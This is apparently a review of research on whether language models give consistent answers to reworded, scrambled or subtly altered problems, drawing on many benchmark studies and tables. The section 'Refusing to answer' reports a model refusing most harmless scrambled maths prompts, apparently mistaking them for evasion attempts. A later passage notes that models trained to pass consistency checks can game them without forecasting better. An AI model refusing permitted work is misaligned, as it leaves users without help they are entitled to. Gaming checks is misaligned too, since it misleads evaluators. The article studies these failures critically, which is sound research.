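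These consistency figures are hard to reconcile with high accuracy. If full consistency means answering all four forms correctly, a model that is fully consistent on 5% of problems fails at least one form of the other 95%. Its average accuracy is then at most 5% + 95% × 3/4, or about 76%, and probably much lower. So either most of the models found the problems hard in every form, or full consistency requires more than four correct answers. The human figure implies that people found the problems easy, whereas people in Negi's comparison were less accurate than the largest models. The two studies used different tasks, and neither shows how consistent people are in general.

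In *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag et al., 2026), mathematicians rewrote 30 university-level theorems by hand so that they looked substantially different. One theorem describes the set of all weighted averages of three points, and its rewrite describes the smallest convex set containing them, which is the same triangle. The researchers then asked 14 systems to prove both versions of each theorem in Lean.

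| System | Proved only the original | Proved only the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 |

No system did better on the rewrites, and Yuan and colleagues stress that the pattern recurs across model families. However, six of the 14 systems had the same counts, four losses and two gains, and several are versions of one another, so they may all have failed on the same few theorems. Even the 6–0 split, which would occur by chance about 3% of the time, is weak evidence because it is the most extreme of 14 results. The two triangle theorems may also differ in difficulty, because someone who starts from "smallest convex set" has to show that every other convex set containing the points includes the triangle.

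Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used long problems that require only simple reasoning. Each problem describes a queue by comparing neighbours, in shuffled order, and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The rewrite turns sentences like "Amy is in front of Bob" into "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles them again. The problems allow a shortcut, because each end of the queue appears in only one sentence, and that sentence shows which end it is. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right, and how often its answers to the original and rewritten problems agreed, at different settings for how much it reasons before answering.

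| Queue length and reasoning effort | Right on original | Right on rewrite | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1,024 people, none | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| 4 to 1,024 people, low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 4 to 1,024 people, high | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 2,048 people, low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| 2,048 people, high | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the inconsistency for queues of up to 1,024 people. The inconsistency returned with 2,048 people, but Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented these problems, so length may not be the only cause. At this length, low effort produced more agreement than high effort but much lower accuracy, because the model mostly gave the same answer regardless of the question.

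Shuffling the sentences changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Reversing the relation in every sentence lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original problems and 72% on the rewrites, but in a third of the pairs it solved only one of the two versions.

Negation seems to be another weak point. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 350 families of logically equivalent questions, such as "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and the same question with two negations added. Models gave inconsistent answers mainly on rewrites with several negations rather than on ordinary rephrasings. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it struggled mainly with quantifiers such as "every" and "some".

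### Puzzles with swapped letters

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes more severe changes, to the text itself. It rewrites 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. A typical puzzle gives some words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new ones. The rewrites swap letters throughout the foreign text, and the correct answers change by the same swap, so this is a test of equivariance.

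Swapping letters at random could make a puzzle unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i and -suz after o or u. A solver can notice this pattern only if the vowels stay in their pairs, so the researchers allowed swaps of whole pairs but did not split them. They wrote such rules by hand for every puzzle. Two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists checked a sample of the rewritten puzzles and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them.

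The best score among 15 models was about 59% on the original puzzles and 48% on the swapped versions. Khouja and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the models' knowledge of the languages. When they removed the clues needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the swapped ones. The drop was larger for languages with more written material. Scores fell similarly on puzzles that were still unpublished, so the models can't simply have been recalling the answers.

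Unfamiliar spelling itself makes the puzzles harder. When the researchers randomly gave 172 people either an original or a swapped version of six easier puzzles, those with the swapped versions did 5.7% worse. But most of the models' loss need not involve inconsistency. A Turkish speaker would also do better on the original, because they could use what they already know. The comparison shows how much of a model's score depends on such knowledge, and the score on the swapped version better measures its ability to infer rules.

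### Is a scrambled problem still the same problem?

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) went further and scrambled the entire statement, applying 13 changes to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The milder ones either insert "not not" before adjectives and numbers or replace words with their opposites and list the replacements. Others reverse the letters of every word, alternate the letters of two problems, or write the text back and forth across a grid. A computer program can undo each change exactly. The prompt describes the change and tells the model to decode the text before solving the problem, except for "not not", which needs no explanation.

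Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% and 53% for the open models Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B. All the models did fairly well when words were replaced, but Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to zero on some of the changes that split words into separate letters. Text direction also affected accuracy. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%, respectively.

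A scrambled problem contains the same information as the original but takes more computation to solve, because the solver has to decode it first. Decoding alone can cause a large drop in accuracy. A model that decodes each character correctly with probability 99.9% will decode a 400-character problem without error only 67% of the time. Not every error matters, but a wrong digit usually does. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the two grids probably reflect the decoding step, since the problems are identical once decoded.

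Decoding a scrambled problem can also interfere with solving it. Golikov and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, and decoding uses some of those tokens. In a separate experiment, they gave models several unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models did worse as the number of earlier problems grew. Long decoding might have a similar effect.

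The benchmark is more informative about models that pass than about models that fail. GPT-5.4 must have decoded and solved nearly all the problems it can normally solve, which is strong evidence that its success does not depend on the text looking familiar. Qwen3-30B's failures could come from decoding, from reasoning, or from running out of tokens. To separate these causes, researchers could grade the decoded text as well as the final answer, then give the model its own decoded version in a fresh prompt. Golikov and colleagues describe the decoding as trivial for someone with pen and paper, but they did not test people.

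### Refusing to answer

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, almost as much as the weakest open model, but mostly because it refused the vast majority of prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to wrongly treat scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions, since people disguise harmful requests this way. They did not test this explanation.

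A refusal counts as a flip because the model answers the original correctly and doesn't answer the rewrite. However, a refusal is little evidence of whether the model could solve the problem. A model that refuses half of the scrambled prompts and solves 95% of the rest scores 47.5%, the same as a model that attempts them all and gets 52.5% wrong. The difference matters to users because they can see a refusal and try again with ordinary text, but may not notice a wrong answer.

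Researchers should therefore report refusals separately, along with accuracy on the prompts that the model attempted. That accuracy can be inflated if the model refuses the most heavily scrambled prompts and attempts the easier ones. The refusals are still a form of inconsistency, because each prompt decodes to a harmless mathematics problem, and a model that can decode it has no good reason to treat it differently from the original.

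### Why difficulty matters

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy held steady when Kirtane and colleagues reworded problems it solved 96% of the time, but fell 3 to 6 percentage points when Hao and colleagues renamed variables in problems it solved 78% of the time. One reason may be that the same sensitivity to rewording lowers accuracy most on problems a model solves about half the time. If rewording halved the odds of success on every problem, the success rate would fall from 97% to 94% on an easy problem, from 50% to 33% on a harder one, and from 5% to about 3% on one the model almost never solves.

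Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, found conflicting evidence on whether models' success is more robust on easier problems. In the challenge whose data they used, a model's success on a problem counted as robust if no type of rewrite lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points. On olympiad problems, success was more robust on easier problems, but in the MATH collection it was more robust on harder ones. They attribute most of this reversal to rewrites that moved a problem to another domain, which were applied more often to easy MATH problems. Among 39 MATH problems without such rewrites, success was again more robust on the easier ones, but they chose this subset after seeing the reversal.

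On solved MATH problems, these changes of domain lowered the accuracy of one small DeepSeek model by at least 25 points in 86% of cases. The same model lost less than one point when Kirtane and colleagues changed the stories in their problems. Such a large difference for the same model probably comes from the rewrites, which may have changed the problems or made them harder. On the olympiad problems, by contrast, each type of surface change caused the largest loss in at most 10% of cases. Added premises that contradicted the problem caused the largest loss in 43% of cases, but these figures come from only seven problems.

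Random variation is also greatest on problems of intermediate difficulty. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports results from 20 runs per model on each of 100 hard questions, always in the same wording. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in only 15% of its runs, but it solved 44 questions at least once. It was right about a third of the time on those questions, so two runs could differ in correctness on up to 44% of them.

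The newest large models in these rewriting studies are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all from before the summer of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 91 on the 100 Leipzig questions, while GPT-5.5 solved 75 of them at least once in 20 runs. Fewer of these problems are borderline for a model this strong, so rewording them should lower its score less. Measuring its sensitivity to rewording would require problems hard enough that it sometimes fails them in their original wording.

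## Do models notice when a small edit changes the problem?

Replacing "gives away" with "receives" in the pens problem changes the correct answer from 7 to 17, whereas a thorough paraphrase leaves it at 7. A model can overreact, changing its answer because of something irrelevant such as a name, or it can miss a relevant change and carry on as before. Invariance tests detect overreactions. Researchers detect misses with the converse test, in which a small change in wording changes the correct answer or the method needed to reach it.

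A high invariance score means little unless the model is also tested on small edits that change the problem, because a model that recites a remembered answer will repeat it for every paraphrase it still recognises. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) therefore pairs paraphrases with small edits that alter the meaning, and notes that a memorising model may fail on the paraphrases too. A bias towards one answer can also look like invariance. Thomas and Thomas acknowledge that their theorems skew towards TRUE, so a model biased towards that answer could score well.

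### When the old method stops working

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied the converse test to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection of competition problems. Twelve doctoral students made a simple and a hard edit to each problem, altering as little text as possible and always changing the answer. The original method still works after the simple edit, which is usually a new number, but not after the hard one.

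In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The three sit in consecutive seats with probability 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a set order, and the question is how likely the first is to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The person in the middle seat must now speak second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of 20 attempts. In one wrong attempt, it worked out that the three must sit together and answered 1/12, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

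The table shows the accuracy of six of the 18 models.

| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The strongest models had little trouble with the simple edits. o1-mini got 14 of the simply edited problems wrong, and none of its wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem. All 18 models did worse on the hard edits, but those problems also need harder mathematics, so a model could notice the change and still fail.

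To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors. They estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from applying a learned method or assumption that no longer fitted. o1-mini failed 56 hard edits after solving an easier version of the same problem. If 40% of those failures had this cause, it lowered o1-mini's score by about 8 points, half of its total drop. But with only 20 errors read, o1-mini's true share could be from about 20% to 60%.

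Checking for repeated answers would not have found most of these misses, because only 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers to the hard edits matched the answer to the original problem. Some misses were small. In one original problem, the task is to find all whole numbers n that satisfy an equation. The hard edit changes the equation and requires only the smallest n. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of just 10.

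Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before giving them the hard edit. This corrected 24 of o1-mini's answers and made 24 correct ones wrong. They concluded that the example both helps and misleads. But o1-mini's answers vary from run to run anyway, so some of these changes were probably due to chance.

All of these models are now old. Vals AI no longer adds new models to *MATH 500* (2026), its leaderboard for problems from the same collection, because scores are so high. Gemini 3 Pro led it in January 2026 with 96.4%. Current models may well handle the hard edits better too, but a high score on the original problems doesn't guarantee it, since o1-mini scored 94% on those and lost 16 points on the hard edits.

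### Robust and spurious answers

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is a contest for AI systems on unseen olympiad-level problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion competition in which entrants receive a problem that a model solves correctly and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the problem is changed. The hope is that the model's internal activity will reveal this.

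The organisers change problems in seven ways. Six of them keep the answer: rephrasing, renaming, moving the problem to another domain, adding distractors, adding typos, and expert edits that exploit mathematical conventions. The seventh makes the problem unsolvable, for example by removing a premise or adding a contradictory one, so the right response is to report that there is no solution. A model's result therefore depends both on how often it overreacts to edits that keep the answer and on how often it misses edits that make the problem unsolvable.

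Štefánik and colleagues define a correct answer as spurious if the model fails on most of the changed versions, and as robust otherwise. The published labels follow a different rule, which Ishraq and colleagues checked against all 82 published cases. The labels cover only problems that the model always solves in the original wording. An answer is labelled robust if no type of change lowers accuracy by more than 10 points, and spurious if any type lowers it by at least 25. Cases in between get no label. Suppose a model solves 70% of the versions with typos and all the other versions. Its answer is robust under the definition but spurious under the labelling rule.

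In the olympiad results that Ishraq and colleagues analysed for their competition entry, contradictory premises mattered far more than surface changes. If that is typical, "spurious" mostly means that the model overlooked a contradiction, which is little evidence of how it solved the original problem.

That analysis covered only seven problems, though, and labels are scarce throughout. The organisers' main set has 71 labels for 36 problems, and some of those problems differ only in one constant. Whenever two models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed, so the 71 labels contain much less information than 71 independent results. Ishraq and colleagues' method predicts from a model's internal activity how much reasoning a problem will need, and classifies answers to easier problems as robust. It matched 28 of the 34 labels for small models, while a rule based on problem length matched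 24. On the 14 hidden cases for small models, it got 10 right, one more than giving each model the same verdict every time.

### Contradictory, false and missing premises

In a related test, Ishraq and colleagues used competition problems that others had edited to include a contradiction and that people had then checked. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small reasoning model, did not point out the contradiction in any of 274 samples, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, reached its limit of about 16,000 tokens in 79% of samples, so its results are weak evidence of what it would have concluded.

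With twice as many tokens and a prompt that allowed it to decline, Qwen3.5-4B flagged 23% of contradictions in the fifth of problems whose text was most familiar to it and 39% in the least familiar fifth. A model may check a problem less carefully when it resembles one from training. But the association between familiarity and missed contradictions was weaker among problems of similar length, where it could have been due to chance.

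Larger models also accept false premises. *BrokenMath*, a test from ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, contains 504 false theorems. A language model made them by altering competition problems, mostly from 2025, and experts checked them. GPT-5, the best model tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

When a premise is missing, there is more than one good response. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, distinguish five kinds. Suppose the pens problem said only that Anna starts with "some boxes of 4 pens". A model could respond in these ways, from worst to best in their ranking:

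- It silently assumes a number of boxes and answers 7.
- It answers 7 and states that it has assumed 3 boxes.
- It replies that the problem cannot be solved as stated.
- It answers 4n − 5, where n is the number of boxes.
- It asks how many boxes Anna had.

Tong and colleagues tested models on 274 incomplete problems (coincidentally the same number as Skywork's samples) and used GPT-5 to classify the responses. Qwen3-8B initially scored 22.8. Further training that rewarded only correct final answers to complete problems raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 83.7% to 93.9%, but lowered its score on incomplete problems to 8.7. So a model can get better at solving problems while getting worse at recognising those with no definite answer. When about 30% of the training problems were incomplete and the reward favoured asking for the missing information, the score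 rose to 51.7 and accuracy on GSM8K was 91.5%.

A model that answers an incomplete problem may still have noticed that information is missing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) distinguishes detecting missing information from declining to answer. The final answer alone does not show whether the model missed the omission or noticed it and answered anyway.

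### Measuring both errors

Researchers can measure both errors by starting from problems that a model reliably solves and giving each one a surface change and a content change of similar difficulty. The overreaction rate is the share of surface changes after which the model's answer changes. The miss rate is the share of content changes after which the model still gives the original answer. Researchers need to count other wrong answers after a content change separately and read the solutions, because the model may have noticed the change and then made a mistake, or applied the old method to the new numbers.

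A model that always repeats the original answer has an overreaction rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%. A model that calls every altered problem unsolvable has the opposite rates. Both models average 50%, so evaluations should report the two rates separately.

*MemoReason* (2026) separates questions about documents in a similar way. It replaces familiar names and numbers in the documents with fictitious ones, which changes the correct answers to some questions but not others. All nine models did significantly worse than on the real documents when the answer should change. On the other questions, results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5.

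*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open models on chains of rules such as "If A then B" and "If B then C". The models were told that A holds and had to say whether the last statement in the chain was True, False or Indeterminate. One test added up to 128 irrelevant rules. Another added a premise that contradicted a statement in the middle of the chain, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The last row of the table shows an imaginary model that always answers "True".

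| Model | Right with 128 irrelevant rules | Right with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 100% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (reasoning) | 100% | 42.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 100% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 80% | 72.5% |
| Always "True" | 100% | 0% |

Gemma and Mistral seem to ignore irrelevant rules perfectly and miss nearly every contradiction. But the right answer to every problem without a contradiction was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would do just as well as Gemma without reading the rules. Gemma and Mistral could write at most 128 tokens, which left them little room to reason, while the reasoning models could write thousands.

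The scoring of contradictions is debatable too. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is defensible, and the prompt did not specify what to answer if premises conflicted. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both points. Whichever answer counts as correct, the order of the premises should not change it, yet the DeepSeek model answered "Indeterminate" in 90% of trials when the contradiction came last and 55% when it came first, with 20 trials for each order.

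Some of these faults would be easy to fix. The prompt could state what to answer when premises conflict. Some chains could end in "False", and others could lack a rule, so that "Indeterminate" would be correct without any contradiction. A model that always answered "True" would then fail those problems. A high score on problems with irrelevant rules would then be evidence that the model followed the chain.

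## What can invariance tests show when no right answer is known?

Most of the experiments so far used problems with known answers. Some questions have no known answer, because they are about future events or because the system is better at the task than anyone who could check its work. A tester can still compare the system's answers to equivalent problems, and if they differ, at least one is wrong.

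The same reasoning covers relations other than equality. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecast that Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. Argentina can't win without surviving the group stage, so its chance of surviving it must be at least 50%. A forecaster who also puts that chance at 40% has made a mistake, whatever happens in the tournament.

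### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998 as a response to what *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) calls the oracle problem, the lack of any affordable way to find out what a program's output should be. A test has four steps:

1. Take an input, such as the problem about Anna's pens.
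2. Apply a transformation with a known effect on the correct answer. Renaming Anna should leave the answer unchanged, and giving her another box of 4 pens should raise it by 4.
3. Run the system on both inputs.
4. Compare the outputs. If they don't stand in the expected relation, the system has made at least one mistake.

The tester doesn't have to work out that Anna has 7 pens left. *LLMORPH* (2026), a tool for testing language models, implements 36 of the 191 such relations its developers have collected.

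The second step is the weak point, because a rewrite can change the problem, as several of FormInv's paraphrases did. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by transforming logical formulas instead of sentences.

Their method, logic-grounded metamorphic testing, takes problems written in both English and logical notation, applies a law of logic to the notation, and uses a language model to translate the result into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The tested model judges whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises, and its answer should be the same for both versions. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 3,091 pairs of problems. The table shows how often the two answers differed, averaged across the models.

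| What changes | Example | Verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| The set of premises | Reordering or repeating premises | 16.3% |
| The form of a statement | "Every A is B" becomes "Everything is either not A or B" | 24.8% |
| Names and terms | "Social media application" becomes "property P" | 33.1% |
| The conclusion | Adding "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the most consistent model, giving different verdicts on 20.8% of all pairs, and DeepSeek Reasoner was the least consistent, at 29.4%. Four of the models always chose the most likely token, so chance had little effect on their verdicts. The other two, both reasoning models, did not, so some of their disagreements may be due to chance rather than the rewriting.

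Few of the disagreements seem to come from faulty rewrites. GPT-5.4 screened 360 of them and flagged 54 as suspicious. People checked those 54 and found four bad translations and one misread answer. The error rate is therefore at least 1.4%, and it could be higher because nobody checked the 306 cases that GPT-5.4 passed.

### Chess positions, sports records and bail

Fluri and colleagues wanted a way to check systems that outperform the people judging them. Their main example was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People can't tell whether a rating of 0.3 is right, but even an amateur knows that certain positions must have the same rating. If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, turning the board by 90 degrees doesn't change either player's prospects. If a player has only one legal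 move, making it can't change their prospects either.

The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Change | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
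| Exchanging the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0% because White could now force checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Since Leela still beats every human, these checks are better at finding individual mistakes than at measuring overall strength.

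Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on forecasts and legal decisions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sports record would be worse in a later year, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant bail after the researchers added crimes to the defendant's record. The sports check relies only on the definition of a record, but the bail check assumes that a longer criminal record should never help a defendant, a principle of justice that someone could in theory reject.

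### Betting against a forecaster

A bettor can exploit a forecaster who gives one event two probabilities. The earlier forecaster put the chance of rain at 60% in one wording and 80% in another. If the forecaster will buy or sell bets at those prices, the bettor can pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it rains, then sell the forecaster an identical ticket for 80 cents. She keeps the 20-cent difference whatever the weather, because the dollar she receives if it rains covers the dollar she owes, and both tickets are worthless if it stays dry.

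Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into a measure of inconsistency. They imagined a market whose price moves as the bettor trades, which limits her profit. If she moves a price from p to p′, she gains ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where a negative number is a loss. When the forecaster has given one event the probabilities p and q, her best plan is to move both prices to the same value, which guarantees her

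−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

If the forecasts are 60% and 80%, she moves both prices to about 71% and makes 4.9 cents whatever the outcome. Forecasts of 50% and 60% would earn her 1 cent, and Paleka and colleagues counted any profit of 1 cent or more as a failure. Forecasts of 1% and 11% are also 10 points apart, but they would earn her 5.7 cents because one is eleven times the other.

Researchers applied ten consistency checks to forecasters based on eight models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the paraphrase check on 56% of questions from prediction markets and 53% of questions based on news articles. Some of these failures may reflect variation between runs.

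The events in these questions had already happened, so Paleka and colleagues could also measure accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with inaccuracy across forecasters. The last row gives the same correlation for errors on MMLU, a general test of knowledge.

| Measure | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
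|---|---|---|
| One event in two wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its negation (should add up to 100%) | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Invariance to paraphrase was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, at least on the news questions. The check on conditional probabilities was much better, perhaps because passing it requires three different forecasts to fit together. But it was the best of ten checks tested on a small group of forecasters, so its true correlation is probably lower. The ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU scores did, which suggests much of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical tests, gave higher overall correlations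 of 0.85 and 0.66.

### Moral advice and the word "no"

Moral dilemmas may have no agreed answer, but advice about them can still be contradictory. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The question can be phrased as whether they should leave the meeting to help, or whether they should stay in the meeting rather than help. Answering "no" to both is contradictory, because the first "no" means staying and the second means leaving.

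Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no", whichever option that meant. In one study they gave 491 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. According to 404 Media, the average gap between the "yes" and "no" wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. Indecision doesn't explain the models' gap, because someone who finds two options evenly balanced has no reason to favour whichever one goes with "no".

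The bias probably comes from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed the bias, but the version without that training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. This comparison covers only one family of models.

A model that tends to answer "no" may favour the word, its position in the list of options, or the verdict it expresses. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these by varying the question, the order of the options and their labels across twenty dilemmas and ten newer models. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias towards "no" of 0.91, where 1 is the largest possible. The word contributed 0.70 and the position 0.21. Reasoning removed most of the bias.

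GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias (0.08) when it answered "yes" or "no", but its bias towards the affirmative answer was 0.42 when the letters A and B stood for the two answers. A model can therefore pass a test with reversed questions but fail it when the answer labels change. Oh and Demberg (2025) had already found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgements.

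Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the responses. The classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, and the decisions correlated strongly (median 0.87) with separate numerical ratings of the same options. These models thus seem to have fairly stable leanings on the dilemmas, but yes-or-no questions distort those leanings.

Averaging over wordings can make unstable answers look stable, though. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, and used the answers to rank seven moral principles. Each model judged six sets of violations. In 26 of the 30 cases, reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking or the contradictions that prevented one. A change could be as small as two neighbouring principles swapping places, but some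 changes were much larger. In one case, the principle that Grok had ranked as the worst to violate fell to sixth. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had similar, orderly rankings that resembled people's, yet these matched none of the rankings from individual sets. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less stable.

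*Alignment from equivariance II*, a blog post, proposes testing whether a model's moral verdict stays the same when the question is translated. The model answers a question such as "Should I do X?" in English, then translates the question into German and answers it again. If the English answer is "yes", the German answer should be "ja". For longer answers, the model judges whether each is a reasonable translation of the other. The test is intended to separate a model's meaning from its wording.

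The proposal has two weaknesses. The same model answers, translates and judges, so a misunderstanding at one stage may recur at the others. The test would also miss the bias that Cheung and colleagues found, because a model that answers "no" to everything in English and "nein" to everything in German would pass. A tester could catch this bias only by reversing the question as well as translating it.

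### Errors that consistency checks miss

A consistency check can't detect an error that occurs in every wording. Zhou and colleagues could count such errors because their logic problems have an answer key. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got both versions right in 61.0% of pairs, gave different verdicts in 20.8%, and gave the same wrong verdict in 18.2%. Comparing its verdicts therefore exposed only about half of the pairs that contained a mistake. Across the six models, this share ranged from 50% to 68%.

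A model can become more accurate and less consistent at the same time. This happened when Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek Reasoner to think step by step, as the table shows.

| Prompt | Right on original | Both right | Verdicts differ | Same wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61.8% | 49.9% | 20.7% | 29.4% |
| Step by step | 72.4% | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |

With the second prompt, the model got more pairs right and repeated the same mistake less than half as often. But in some of the pairs where it had got both answers wrong, it now got only one wrong, which raised the number of disagreements. Someone without the answer key would have concluded that the new prompt made the model worse.

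Consistency also becomes less informative once someone optimises for it. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the checks for paraphrase and negation. They also built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the bettor's guaranteed profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. Averaging two forecasts of one event does improve the Brier score, but only by 0.0025 if they are 10 percentage points apart, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0.25.

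A model trained to pass such checks might likewise learn to pass them without forecasting any better, and passing would then be weak evidence of its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose the checks that the model seems most likely to fail.

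## When does a changed answer count as a failure of reasoning?

If a system answers two statements of one problem differently, at least one answer is wrong. Some researchers draw a much stronger conclusion, that the system does not reason at all. To get there, they need several further claims:

- The two statements really do pose the same problem.
- The answers differ because of the wording and not by chance.
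- The wording interfered with the system's reasoning, rather than with its reading of the text, its arithmetic or its willingness to answer.
- Nothing that reasons would respond to wording in this way.
- What holds for the tested problems holds for the system in general.

Experiments can check whether the rewording left the problem the same, whether chance explains the changed answer, and at what stage the wording had its effect. Whether a reasoner could change its answer because of wording alone depends partly on what one means by "reasoning".

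### Rival explanations

| What may have changed the answer | How to check |
|---|---|
| The paraphrase altered the problem | Have people compare the statements, or rewrite by rules that preserve the answer |
| Answers vary from run to run | Repeat each wording several times |
| New numbers make the arithmetic harder | Match the size of the numbers, or let the system calculate with a program |
| The text is hard to read | Ask for a plain restatement, grade it, then pose the restated problem afresh |
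| An added detail has a sensible reading | Give the problem to people, or warn that some details may be irrelevant |
| The system refused or ran out of tokens | Count these responses separately |
| The system had memorised the original | Compare two new wordings with each other |
| The system relies on a surface pattern | Predict from the pattern which wordings will fail and what the wrong answers will be |

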